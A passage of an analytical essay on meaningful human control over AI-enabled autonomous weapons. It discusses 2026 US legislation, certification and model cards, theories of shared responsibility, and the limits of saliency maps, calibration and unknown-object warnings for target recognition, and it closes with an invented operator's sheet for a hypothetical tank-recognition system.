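Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would make such limits a design requirement. Weapons that use AI would have to complete their engagements within a designated time and area and against a designated set of potential targets, and could not materially expand that set until a commander had reviewed the change. Drones that lose contact could not engage any class or type of target that an authorised operator had not selected beforehand. Read literally, this would let a drone keep attacking tanks after losing contact if the operator had chosen "tank" from the list, and the objects it attacked would then depend on what its model classified as tanks.

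### Certifying the weapon

The engineer Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed in 2019 that regulation be based on testing, with "meaningful human certification" replacing meaningful human control. She argued that people make many targeting mistakes, especially under stress, so having a person in charge does little to guarantee accurate targeting. Cummings wanted rigorous tests to show that autonomous weapons do better than people. Much of the human responsibility would then lie with whoever sets the pass mark and signs the certificate.

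Some American proposals of 2026 take up this idea. ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The developer would have to deliver a "model card", a standard document that describes the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which testers have validated the system, those in which its performance will probably decline, the failures they have found, and the uses for which it is not certified. A card for a target recognition model might state that the tests covered dry farmland in daylight, that the model often mistakes loaded logging trucks for rocket launchers, and that it should not be used in snow. A commander could act on this information without knowing how the model works.

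ARI does not think certification is enough by itself. Its standards include explainability. It also wants a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders.

The HALO Act addresses target recognition most directly in a provision on defensive weapons. It would exempt from its senior review any operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks. But for weapons defending bases or crewed platforms, the exemption would lapse if the engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Reviewers would then have to certify that the weapon can "effectively distinguish" military targets from civilians and civilian objects "in high-clutter environments". That is the right thing to test, but the provision doesn't specify what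 error rate would count as effective.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, takes a different approach. It lists similar defensive weapons as exempt, without the proviso about populated areas. It would also exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if the defence secretary finds after a review that it is "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than supervised alternatives, and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. This resembles Cummings's comparison, except that the weapon is compared with another weapon that has a supervisor. A weapon could therefore qualify because the alternative is bad. The exemption also leaves the finding to the secretary and does not specify whose safety counts or in what surroundings the two weapons must be compared.

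Certificates under the Coons–Reed bill would last three years and also cover "substantially similar" variants. These terms are generous, since any retraining of the model can change the weapon's profile. The bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by sorting weapons according to whether their failure would pose little or no risk to life or a moderate to high risk, but these two levels do not specify what anyone has to judge.

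In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added text largely matching this bill to its draft of the annual defence act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reported that the defence bill, too, does not detail what human judgment would involve. Congress had not passed a final version by early December.

The committee's text would require records of "target selection data and logic". For a learned profile, the recorded logic would presumably be a score, a threshold and the model version, which would help an investigator but explain little. A planned repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses may be more useful, since real incidents can reveal errors that no tester thought of. The committee would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the weapons work as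 anticipated. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### One street on one day

Test results are averages, but a commander has to judge a particular attack. In the invented test from earlier, at the threshold of 0.7, the system treated 20 of 1,000 other vehicles as tanks. That false alarm rate of 2% would be the same whether the errors were spread over all kinds of vehicle or concentrated in one. Suppose that 25 of the 1,000 were lorries carrying pipes, and that all 20 false alarms came from them. The system would then mistake four out of five pipe lorries for tanks, which would make it far more dangerous on a street with a builder's yard. A commander who knows only the 2% rate cannot tell that the risk is higher there, yet the rules on proportionality and precautions apply to the attack on that street, however good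 the average is.

Average performance may also have been measured on data from the wrong region. ARI gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find objects in drone footage and other imagery. Its training data came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the Americans used it to track refugee movements after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it was not much use, and they had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Maven only points out objects to analysts, but ARI worries that a targeting model in the same situation would produce wrong results with high confidence, and that neither the operator nor the system could be relied on to detect the errors.

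Supporters of testing can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that testers can break results down by vehicle type, terrain, light and distance instead of reporting a single average. A commander who reads that the system mistakes lorries carrying pipes for tanks can keep it away from builders' yards without knowing why it makes that mistake. If the tests did not cover conditions like the current ones, the commander should not launch it. Human lookouts also have blind spots, which armies rarely measure this carefully.

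The reply is weaker where nobody thought of the right category. If no tester suspected that long tubes cause errors, the 20 errors are counted under "lorries", where the overall error rate looks acceptable. Knowing something about what the model responds to would help testers decide what to try, even if the commander never hears about it. Fine categories also need a lot of data. A sample of 25 pipe lorries is too small to reliably distinguish an error rate of 65% from one of 90%, and perhaps only two of the 25 were filmed at dusk.

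Limits on the mission can make up for gaps in the tests, but they do so by ruling out attacks. A commander who knows little about the model's errors can still use the weapon in an evacuated valley. To use it on a street, the commander would need test results for similar traffic and light, as well as current information about who is there, and for many streets nobody will have both.

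## The view that control is shared across design, training, testing and command

Some lawyers and philosophers hold that control belongs to the whole organisation that designs, trains, tests and uses the weapon. They argue that no operator can understand a learned target profile as fully as its use requires, and that none needs to, as long as the people at each stage do their part. They regard it as normal for people at one stage to depend on those at another. For example, a commander who reads that a model mistakes pipe lorries for tanks relies on a tester who thought of trying pipe lorries, and the tester relied on the contractor to say which vehicles the training data contained.

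In a retrospective for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff writes that early work on meaningful human control already included the processes and doctrines surrounding an attack, and never demanded physical control over the weapon. Diplomats are now debating a version of this idea. At the expert group's March 2026 session, several states wanted a binding rule that people exercise "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at every stage of a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

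### The pilot who never sees the target

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof studied how Western forces choose their targets, partly by talking to more than fifty military practitioners. A post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), gives Ekelhof's example of a routine mission. An F-16 pilot is ordered to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a weapons recommendation. The pilot flies within range, a computer displays a suggested release time for the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot will probably never see the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. On short-notice missions, the pilot may not even know what kind of target it is.

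The pilot's position is close to that of the button-presser who, according to Roff and Moyes, exercises no real control. Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether the pilot exercises control, but that the better question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions, because intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander had already examined the compound.

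*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) traces those decisions through NATO's six-phase targeting cycle. Before the cycle starts, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences. The force commander then sets objectives, and staff develop and check individual targets, match weapons to them and estimate the civilian harm. The commander approves the targets and assigns them to units, which plan and fly the missions. Analysts then assess the results. The debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on the fifth phase, when somebody releases a weapon, although staff do most of the target selection in the second.

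The F-16 case is only partly comparable to a learned profile, because several people looked at the specific compound. If the same staff approve "tanks in the valley", none of them has looked at the object that the weapon hits. A model picks it out, and the people who built the model may have finished their work before the war began. Ekelhof sees a related danger in software that sifts intelligence for analysts, where choices about how to label data can influence which targets end up on the list, and warns that forces that introduce such tools carelessly could suffer an "unacceptable loss of control". Ekelhof also excludes weapons used in self-defence, because forces using them have no time for an elaborate targeting process. Many of the autonomous weapons now in service, including the Phalanx, are self-defence weapons.

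The lawyer Lena Trabucco includes the model's developers among those who exercise control in a three-part 2025 series in *International Law Studies*, with one article each on developers, commanders and operators. Trabucco's summary of the series in Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, treats the choice of training data as a legal matter because a model trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets. If lawyers are absent at that stage, engineers settle questions of distinction by default. Commanders set the limits of the mission and oversee updates to the weapon. They need to understand the risks thoroughly but don't need to write code. Operators have in some ways the least control of the three groups, though the public tends to imagine them as the last safeguard.

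For a weapon that hunts tanks, the division of labour might look like this:

| People | What they decide | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's data team | Which tanks, places and seasons the model learns from | Where forces will use the weapon |
| Testers | Which conditions and look-alikes to try | How the data team chose its examples |
| Commander | Area, duration, target types and number of strikes | What the model responds to |
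| Operator | Whether to stop the weapon | Why it has picked this object |

### Does a profile that relies on mud track tanks?

People can divide up a task without controlling the result. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), proposes two conditions that any system must meet to be under meaningful human control. It adapts them from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. When people act through a weapon, the weapon is part of that process.

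The first condition, tracking, requires the system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however much software or hardware separates a person from the effects. This means the system must respond both to the relevant facts and to what the relevant people would want done about them.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which knowing something depends partly on what a person would have believed if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a model that distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It may label every test picture correctly, but it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

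The same test works for tanks. A model that recognises a tank standing in mud must still recognise it if it were on asphalt, and must not target a combine harvester standing in the mud instead. A model that relies entirely on mud fails both parts of the test. It does not track the reason "this is a tank", even if every object it has struck so far was one. Tracking must also be demonstrable, so a model that responds to the right features still falls short until somebody has shown that it does. Test pictures of tanks and harvesters on both surfaces might show this, but more pictures from the same muddy training ground would not.

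In practice the condition is more lenient than it sounds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold for a system's reliability. They also allow designers to change a system's surroundings instead of the system itself. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly might stay under control if it has its own lane. An evacuated valley is similar, because a model's confusion about harvesters hardly matters where there are none, though someone still has to judge how easily a harvester could enter the area.

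A commander's reason for attacking a tank also includes that it belongs to the enemy, that destroying it now would bring an advantage, and that the harm to civilians nearby would not be excessive. Even a flawless tank recogniser responds to none of these facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators and their interfaces as part of the system, so people could make these judgements, but not once the weapon is searching alone. They concluded in 2018 that a weapon able to start attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, but left open that future weapons might be, in the right kind of operation.

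The reasons a system tracks need not be the operator's, or even good ones. If a commander seeks an advantage from an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the law, the philosophers consider both conditions satisfied and the commander culpable, because the commander was in control.

### Tracing when a contractor chose the data

The second condition is tracing. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who:

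- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects, given their role.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose that a contractor's data team filmed most of its tanks on muddy training grounds. The team suspects that the model will do worse on roads, but assumes that the army will decide sensibly where to use it. The commander expects to answer for any wrong strike, but believes that the model recognises tanks anywhere. Neither has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same case, with programmers in place of the data team, and conclude that nobody satisfies tracing.

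The simplest remedy is for the contractor to tell the commander about the mud. On this account, users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. A contractor who keeps the data secret violates that second duty. Some of the responsibility may also lie with the official who signed a contract that gave the army no right to see the data. The standard example of tracing responsibility to an earlier decision is a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink.

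Tracing is weaker than the ICRC's requirement that those who plan or decide on the attack understand the weapon, because one well-informed engineer who accepts responsibility could satisfy tracing while the commander remains ignorant. But tracing is stricter than a requirement to follow procedure. The military lawyer Mark Roorda had argued that commanders keep enough control over autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's targeting process properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure can require a commander to assess a weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering and its operators' training, but cannot make the commander capable of assessing them.

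### Different rules for different weapons

Neither condition determines how much control can move to earlier stages. A careful data team can't stop a weapon that malfunctions over a village. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, therefore want people to keep three roles in the use of any weapon. As a "fail-safe actor", a person helps prevent a malfunction from resulting in an unlawful attack. As an "accountability attractor", a person can be held legally responsible for what the weapon does. As a "moral agency enactor", a person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

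How much control these roles require depends on the weapon and its use. Israel's Harpy can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars, and civilians may come into view during that time. Amoroso and Tamburrini find the Harpy more troubling than Israel's Iron Dome or Germany's MANTIS, which defend against incoming projectiles. The Harpy is relatively simple, so a weapon can raise these concerns without a sophisticated recognition model.

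Because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, the two propose a strict default of a high level of human control over the selection and engagement of targets. States could agree internationally on exceptions for particular weapons and uses if they found by consensus that less control would still preserve the three roles. An exception for missile defence at sea is much easier to imagine than one for a drone that hunts vehicles along a road, even if the models are equally accurate. The need for consensus would let a single state block any loosening, which supporters of a strict default may well like. For a weapon with a learned target profile, states would also have to decide whether an exception still held after developers retrained the model.

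### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would loosen the human role instead. They argue that "control" suggests close supervision, which an enemy can cut off by jamming and which wastes the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Their alternative comes from mission command, the approach that NATO and many Western armies profess. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. An autonomous system would likewise act within the commander's intent. (Devitt had introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for something more specific, namely directives that set bounds in advance on what a system may do, modelled on the advance care directives used in medicine.)

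Bunker's 2020 assessment of how well the principles of mission command suit machines gives reason for doubt. Bunker answers "No" for mutual trust and "Yes and No" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. A lieutenant ordered to stop an armoured column knows the purpose of the order, and would probably not waste a missile on a wreck that the enemy was towing away. A recognition model has only the pattern it learned for the word "tank". The commander can convey some of the intent through limits on area and time, but can convey the rest only by choosing from a list of target types. People therefore have just as much need to know what the model has learned, even if this process is called command.

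### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose the weapon destroys a lorry carrying pipes and kills the driver. The contractor had no pipe lorries in the training data, and nobody had asked for any. The testers recorded such errors under the category "lorries", and the official who accepted the model saw a good overall score. The commander relied on that score when choosing the street, and the operator had four seconds to react. Each of them can blame somebody else with some justification.

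Critics of autonomous weapons think that such cases leave nobody responsible. The Hamburg research institute GIGA concludes that the law cannot assign responsibility for a weapon's unlawful acts, because no single actor understands or controls its decisions well enough to be culpable. Convictions for war crimes usually depend on what the accused knew or intended. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* quotes a warning that those who program and deploy an autonomous weapon may lack the necessary knowledge or intent. If each person in an organisation understands only a small part of how the weapon works, all of them may have this defence.

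Hepworth and colleagues answer that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, so a chain of responsibility is always present. That doesn't follow, because everyone in the pipe lorry case made decisions but none of them knew enough. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) offers a better starting point. It argues that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate because AI mediates what people decide. Accountability would then have to cover the linked errors of the whole system. States are responsible under international law for violations by their armed forces, but this liability does not by itself ensure that anyone in the chain asks about pipe lorries beforehand.

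Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a more convincing reply, because tracing applies before anything goes wrong. They intend it more to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm than to find someone to blame. If nobody in the chain meets both requirements, the weapon is not under meaningful human control, however many people worked on it. Trabucco similarly wants states to specify who exercises judgment, where and when. An army could do this by requiring a named officer to approve or reject each version of the model after studying the data records and the errors for each kind of vehicle. This resembles certification, except that the officer would have to understand where the test scores might be misleading.

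Sharing control was meant to relax the demand that every user understand the system, but the reply still requires one person to understand it. That person's understanding also goes out of date. An officer who knew the weaknesses of one version may know little about the next, and may have moved to another post by the time it arrives. The officer's successor can sign the same form without being able to understand what has changed.

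## What an operator can be told about a learned target profile

An officer who signs for a new version of a model can understand only what someone has found out about it. Legibility is the extent to which a system's users can understand what it will respond to and where it fails. The question of whether a learned target profile is legible can mean why the model matched a particular lorry, what it responds to in general, or in which conditions and on which objects it fails. Engineers can say a good deal about where a model fails, less about what it responds to in general, and little that is reliable about why it made a particular match.

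In the UNIDIR report *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) asked what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable, and how much of each a given use requires. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still listed the "black box" nature of AI among the technological risks. Kroll disputes the metaphor in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that people can always understand a software system at a higher level, through its design and its operational goals. For a target profile, that level includes useful facts, such as whose tanks are in the training data, but not the pattern the model has learned.

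### Why the model matched this object

The usual tool is a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to a score. Some methods calculate, for every pixel, how much the score for "tank" would change if that pixel changed slightly. If *S* is the score and *x* the picture, this is the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*. Grad-CAM makes a similar calculation deeper inside the network, on coarse patches instead of pixels. RISE needs no access to the network's internals. It repeatedly covers random parts of the picture and records which coverings lower the score.

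*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives an example in which RISE maps help an operator. An officer on a submarine looks at a ship that the software cannot clearly classify. It scores 28% for "training ship", which the white paper treats as a rather civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. The maps show that the military score comes mostly from something at the bow and the civilian score from the rigging. The officer zooms in, sees a whaling harpoon, and dives to avoid a collision. The picture was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such maps help. The map also only showed where to look. The officer had to recognise the harpoon by eye, and nobody is there to do that when an autonomous weapon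 is searching alone.

A map can also look convincing when it explains nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights (the learned numbers) of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change drastically. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels so that the network could only memorise them, and some maps still highlighted the object plausibly. The likely reason is that these methods mostly pick out edges. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

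Later work has complicated this result but has not restored much confidence in the maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the same tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, which is closer to what a weapon does. Other researchers delete the parts of a picture that a map marks as important and measure how far the score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that the result depends on what they replace the deleted pieces with, how large those pieces are and which label's score they measure. It also cites a benchmark in which several saliency methods did about as well as a random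 ranking, and experiments in which invisible changes to a picture altered its map.

These maps are hard to check because people can mark where the tank is in a picture but not what the model used, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out. If a model relies on mud, the correct map highlights the mud and looks bad, so a map that neatly covers the tank may be wrong even though it looks good. This makes progress in radar recognition hard to judge. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), for example, recommends its method partly because the maps preserve more detail of the target, which is an advantage only if the network uses the target.

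Saliency maps can still be useful after a strike. If a weapon hit a lorry carrying pipes, an investigator could make a map and find the pipes highlighted, which would be a good reason to run more tests with pipes. But a commander has to judge the attack before the weapon has matched anything, when there is no match for a map to explain.

### What the model responds to in general

Concept-based explanations try to describe the learned pattern in words. Engineers find a component of the network that activates for certain pictures, look at those pictures, and give the component a name such as "tracks" or "long barrel". They can then say how much each named component adds to the score for "tank".

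The names given to a model's components can mislead an operator. *LLEXICORP* (2025), which aims to explain image classifiers to end users, distinguishes cases where the named thing is in the highlighted part of the image from cases where it only tends to appear alongside what is there. A component that people call "sand" may respond to a camel standing on grass, because camels and sand often appear together. A component called "tracks" might likewise respond to churned-up ground with no tracked vehicle on it. The operator would then read that the model looks for tracks, and might be wrongly reassured.

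For radar, engineers can build the explanation into the model instead of adding it afterwards. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) breaks the learned features down into components with a physical meaning. It builds on work with scattering centres, the points on an object that reflect radar strongly. A radar engineer can check whether these components make sense. An operator probably can't, but the engineer might be able to explain them in terms the operator understands.

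Example-based explanations use pictures instead of words. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), written for medical imaging, lists two kinds: prototypes, which are similar examples, and counterfactuals, which show what would have led to a different or opposite answer. A counterfactual for a tank might be the same picture with the mud replaced by asphalt, if that changes the label. People can take in examples quickly, but they have to guess what the examples have in common. An operator shown six pictures of tanks will probably assume the common feature is the tanks, even if the model is relying on the mud around them.

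Removing part of the picture gives firmer answers. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark for radar recognition for more than 25 years, and networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on the strip of ground that remained. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with forty types of civilian vehicle, the figure was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. The vehicle's position in the frame explained very little of this, because a network that saw only the outline of the blanked-out area scored 5.2%.

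Strictly, this shows that the ground gives the vehicle away in these collections, not that an ordinary network uses it. Other results suggest that ordinary networks do:

- When Shaya trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones, a network that saw whole images scored 22.8%, and one that saw only the vehicles scored 30.8%. On new ground, the background was doing harm.
- In an earlier experiment that Shaya cites, researchers removed the ground from the images they gave to an already trained classifier. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when they hid the vehicle (27%). Some of that fall may come from the odd look of the edited images.
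- Another team applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on the surrounding ground for six of the ten vehicle types.

Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a large model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored about the same as the ordinary network on whole images but 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was removed, although one might expect pretraining to make it rely more on the vehicle. A customer who compared only the usual test scores would have missed this difference.

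The tank model that responds to mud is therefore a realistic example. Someone can also tell an operator plainly that the model partly recognises the ground, so it is likely to do worse on ground that was not in its training data. But blanking out the background would not reveal that a model mistakes pipes for gun barrels, because the pipes are on the lorry rather than in the background.

### Where the model works and where it fails

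A performance envelope lists the conditions that testers have tried and the error rates they found in each. Testers can compile it without a theory of how the model works internally. The model card that ARI wants from contractors includes a performance envelope.

Choosing which conditions to list is the difficult part. Shaya trained networks on radar images from some viewing angles and tested them at others, with the same amount of training data each time. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Adding more training angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle. An envelope that listed only "tested from the air" would omit the gap between training and test angles, which can halve the accuracy. Shaya recommends printing that gap beside any accuracy figure, along with the results for the background alone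 and the vehicle alone.

The envelope also has to give a rate for each type of object. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained models on one satellite's radar images of ships and tested them on another's. One model was right 64.5% of the time overall, but it recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing boats.

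### What a confidence score is worth

A user can judge from a score how far to trust a particular match, but only if the score is calibrated. If a model gives 100 objects a score of 0.8 for being tanks and about 80 of them are tanks, its scores are calibrated at that level. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines calibration for object detectors this way and adds that it often breaks down when conditions change.

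Networks don't produce calibrated scores automatically. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) found that the raw scores from a network used to detect whether a picture contained a vehicle were too close to 0 and 1. Engineers can correct this with a curve that converts each raw score into the frequency with which the model was right. They need labelled examples to draw the curve, and it becomes less accurate the more those examples differ from the conditions where the system is used. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a test on handwritten and printed digits in which the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points on the familiar kind of image and about 16 on a different kind. Better calibration also doesn't mean fewer mistakes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study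 in fog where recalibration improved the scores but the detector still located objects less well.

Calibration, like the share of correct matches, depends on the mix of vehicles. If a score of 0.8 is accurate when there is one tank for every ten other vehicles, the odds that a vehicle with that score is a tank are 4 to 1. With one tank for every hundred other vehicles, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance, but the screen still shows 0.8.

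In the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) doubts that giving operators a probability helps them. If a screen gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, the operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% might be. It's also unclear whether the screen should show this as 87% certainty or 13% uncertainty.

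A system can give the operator a set of possible labels instead of a number. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) tries this on aerial pictures. Engineers choose how often the set should contain the right label, say 95% of the time, and use a separate batch of labelled pictures to work out how large the sets must be. An ambiguous vehicle might get the set "tank or self-propelled howitzer", and the weapon could hold fire unless the set contained "tank" alone. A set is easier to act on than a number like 0.87. But the 95% is an average, and it holds only where the new pictures resemble the labelled ones. Lorries carrying pipes made up 2.5% of the other vehicles in the earlier invented test, so the system could mislabel all of them and still meet the guarantee.

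### Warnings about unfamiliar objects

Ideally the system would recognise when an object is unlike anything in its training data, and warn the operator or hold fire, but an ordinary classifier has to choose among the labels it knows. When Shaya gave a network training images at the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few, it recognised those few only 9.0% of the time and gave most of their images the label of a better-represented type. It had recognised them 22.4% of the time when no type had training images at that angle, so improving the data for some vehicles made recognition of others worse.

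Awais and colleagues tested four kinds of warning by leaving one type of ship out of the training data and checking whether the score for unfamiliarity was higher for those ships. One of the better scores works by distance. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, *z*, and the average list for the known ships of type *c* is *μ*<sub>c</sub>. The score is the distance from *z* to the nearest of these averages:

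*s* = min<sub>c</sub> ‖*z* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>‖

The researchers measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen unknown ship scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, so 50% is no better than chance. For tankers, the best result from six models was 88% on one satellite's images and 48% on the other's. MC-dropout, a popular alternative that repeats the prediction with random parts of the classifier switched off and measures how much the answers vary, stayed at around 50% throughout. The distance scores were also poor at detecting when the classifier mistook one known type for another.

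Warnings that an object is unknown are least reliable when they matter most. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) explains that unknown objects that closely resemble a known type may not stand out, and a weapon is likely to strike an unknown object that closely resembles a tank. A review of the radar field, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), lists reliable warnings of this kind as future work, which seems right. A warning still gives an operator good reason to hold fire, but the fact that none appeared is a poor reason to shoot.

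### Getting it onto a screen

Puscas distinguishes explainability, which concerns what a machine did, from display transparency, which shows what it is doing now. Display transparency is arguably more useful in combat, while explanations can improve an operator's general understanding of the system when there is time to study them. Most of the explanation tools Puscas reviewed made sense mainly to machine-learning experts. They could also overload an operator who had seconds to decide, or make a wrong idea of the system more persuasive. Puscas concludes that explainable AI is a "limited solution", and also worries that if a system were ever fully transparent, the operator who had seen the explanation might bear all the blame for an error.

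Manufacturers already offer interfaces of this sort. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes Sidekick, Collins Aerospace software that flew a semi-autonomous combat aircraft for four hours in February 2026 while a human supervised from the ground. Sidekick shows the operator combined sensor data and recommendations, but seeing what the system proposes isn't the same as knowing what a recognition model has learned. The article also notes that many suppliers keep their algorithms proprietary, which limits what government reviewers can examine. An army could therefore remove some of the opacity by insisting on different contract terms.

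Operators could learn much of what is useful to them before the mission, from a sheet of paper rather than the screen. Puscas wants training to cover where a system is most vulnerable and how its behaviour changes between environments, and to prevent "habit transfer", where operators treat a new interface like the old one.

### One page for an invented system

Military lawyers have begun to list what such a sheet might cover. *Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026) presented a toolkit meant to give developers, evaluators, commanders and operators a shared vocabulary. Its factors include the training data, performance figures, updates, the type of environment, the presence of civilians and what the enemy is doing. An operator needs only some of this. The page below is for an invented system that recognises tanks with a camera. It uses the figures from the earlier invented test at a threshold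 of 0.7, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Operator's statement | |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 4.2, threshold 0.7, approved 12 October 2026. If the weapon displays any other version, do not rely on this page. |
| Target types | Tanks only. |
| Tested conditions | Daylight, clear weather, farmland and country roads, camera looking down at 30 to 45 degrees. |
| Not tested | Dusk, night, snow, smoke, towns, camouflage nets, decoys. |
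| Tanks recognised | 80 of 100 (71–87%). On mud 42 of 50, on asphalt 38 of 50. |
| Other vehicles treated as tanks | 20 of 1,000 (1.3–3.1%). |
| Known confusions | Lorries carrying pipes: 20 of 25 (61–91%). All other vehicles in the test: 0 of 975 (0–0.4%), including farm machinery on mud, 0 of 30 (0–11%). |
| Unfamiliar objects | The weapon holds fire after a warning, but warnings are unreliable. In a separate trial with 40 tracked cranes, which were not in the training data, it gave 14 warnings and treated 20 cranes as tanks (35–65%). |
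| What to expect | Among 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles in the tested mix: about 8 correct matches and 20 wrong ones. With no pipe lorries or unfamiliar types present: about 8 correct and up to 4 wrong. |
| Not known | Why pipes cause errors. Testers suspect that they resemble gun barrels. |
| Questions to | The officer who approved this version, by name. |

The ranges show how much the result might be due to chance. The 30 farm machines caused no false alarms, but a sample of 30 could plausibly contain none even if the true rate were one in nine. With 50 tanks on each surface, the difference between mud and asphalt is too small to distinguish from chance. The ranges assume that every vehicle in the test was different. A hundred pictures of the same four tanks would give the same range but much less information. The ranges don't apply to dusk or snow, where the error rate might be far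 outside them.

The page gives no confidence scores, because the operator would have to adjust them for the traffic on the road. The expected numbers of right and wrong matches are more useful because they already account for traffic, though someone still has to estimate it.

An army could test a draft on hypothetical scenarios before relying on it. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) is UNIDIR's catalogue of such scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, which staff can use to examine technical requirements or train legal advisers. Officers could add the weapon to one of these scenarios and see which questions the draft does not answer.

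### Whether the page is enough

Such a description of the target profile nearly satisfies those who base meaningful human control on tested performance and limits on use. It tells a commander that the weapon is usable at noon in an evacuated valley, that it must be kept away from builders' yards and cranes, and that its behavior at dusk is unknown. Supporters of this view would still want the tests to be conducted honestly and the limits to hold in practice.

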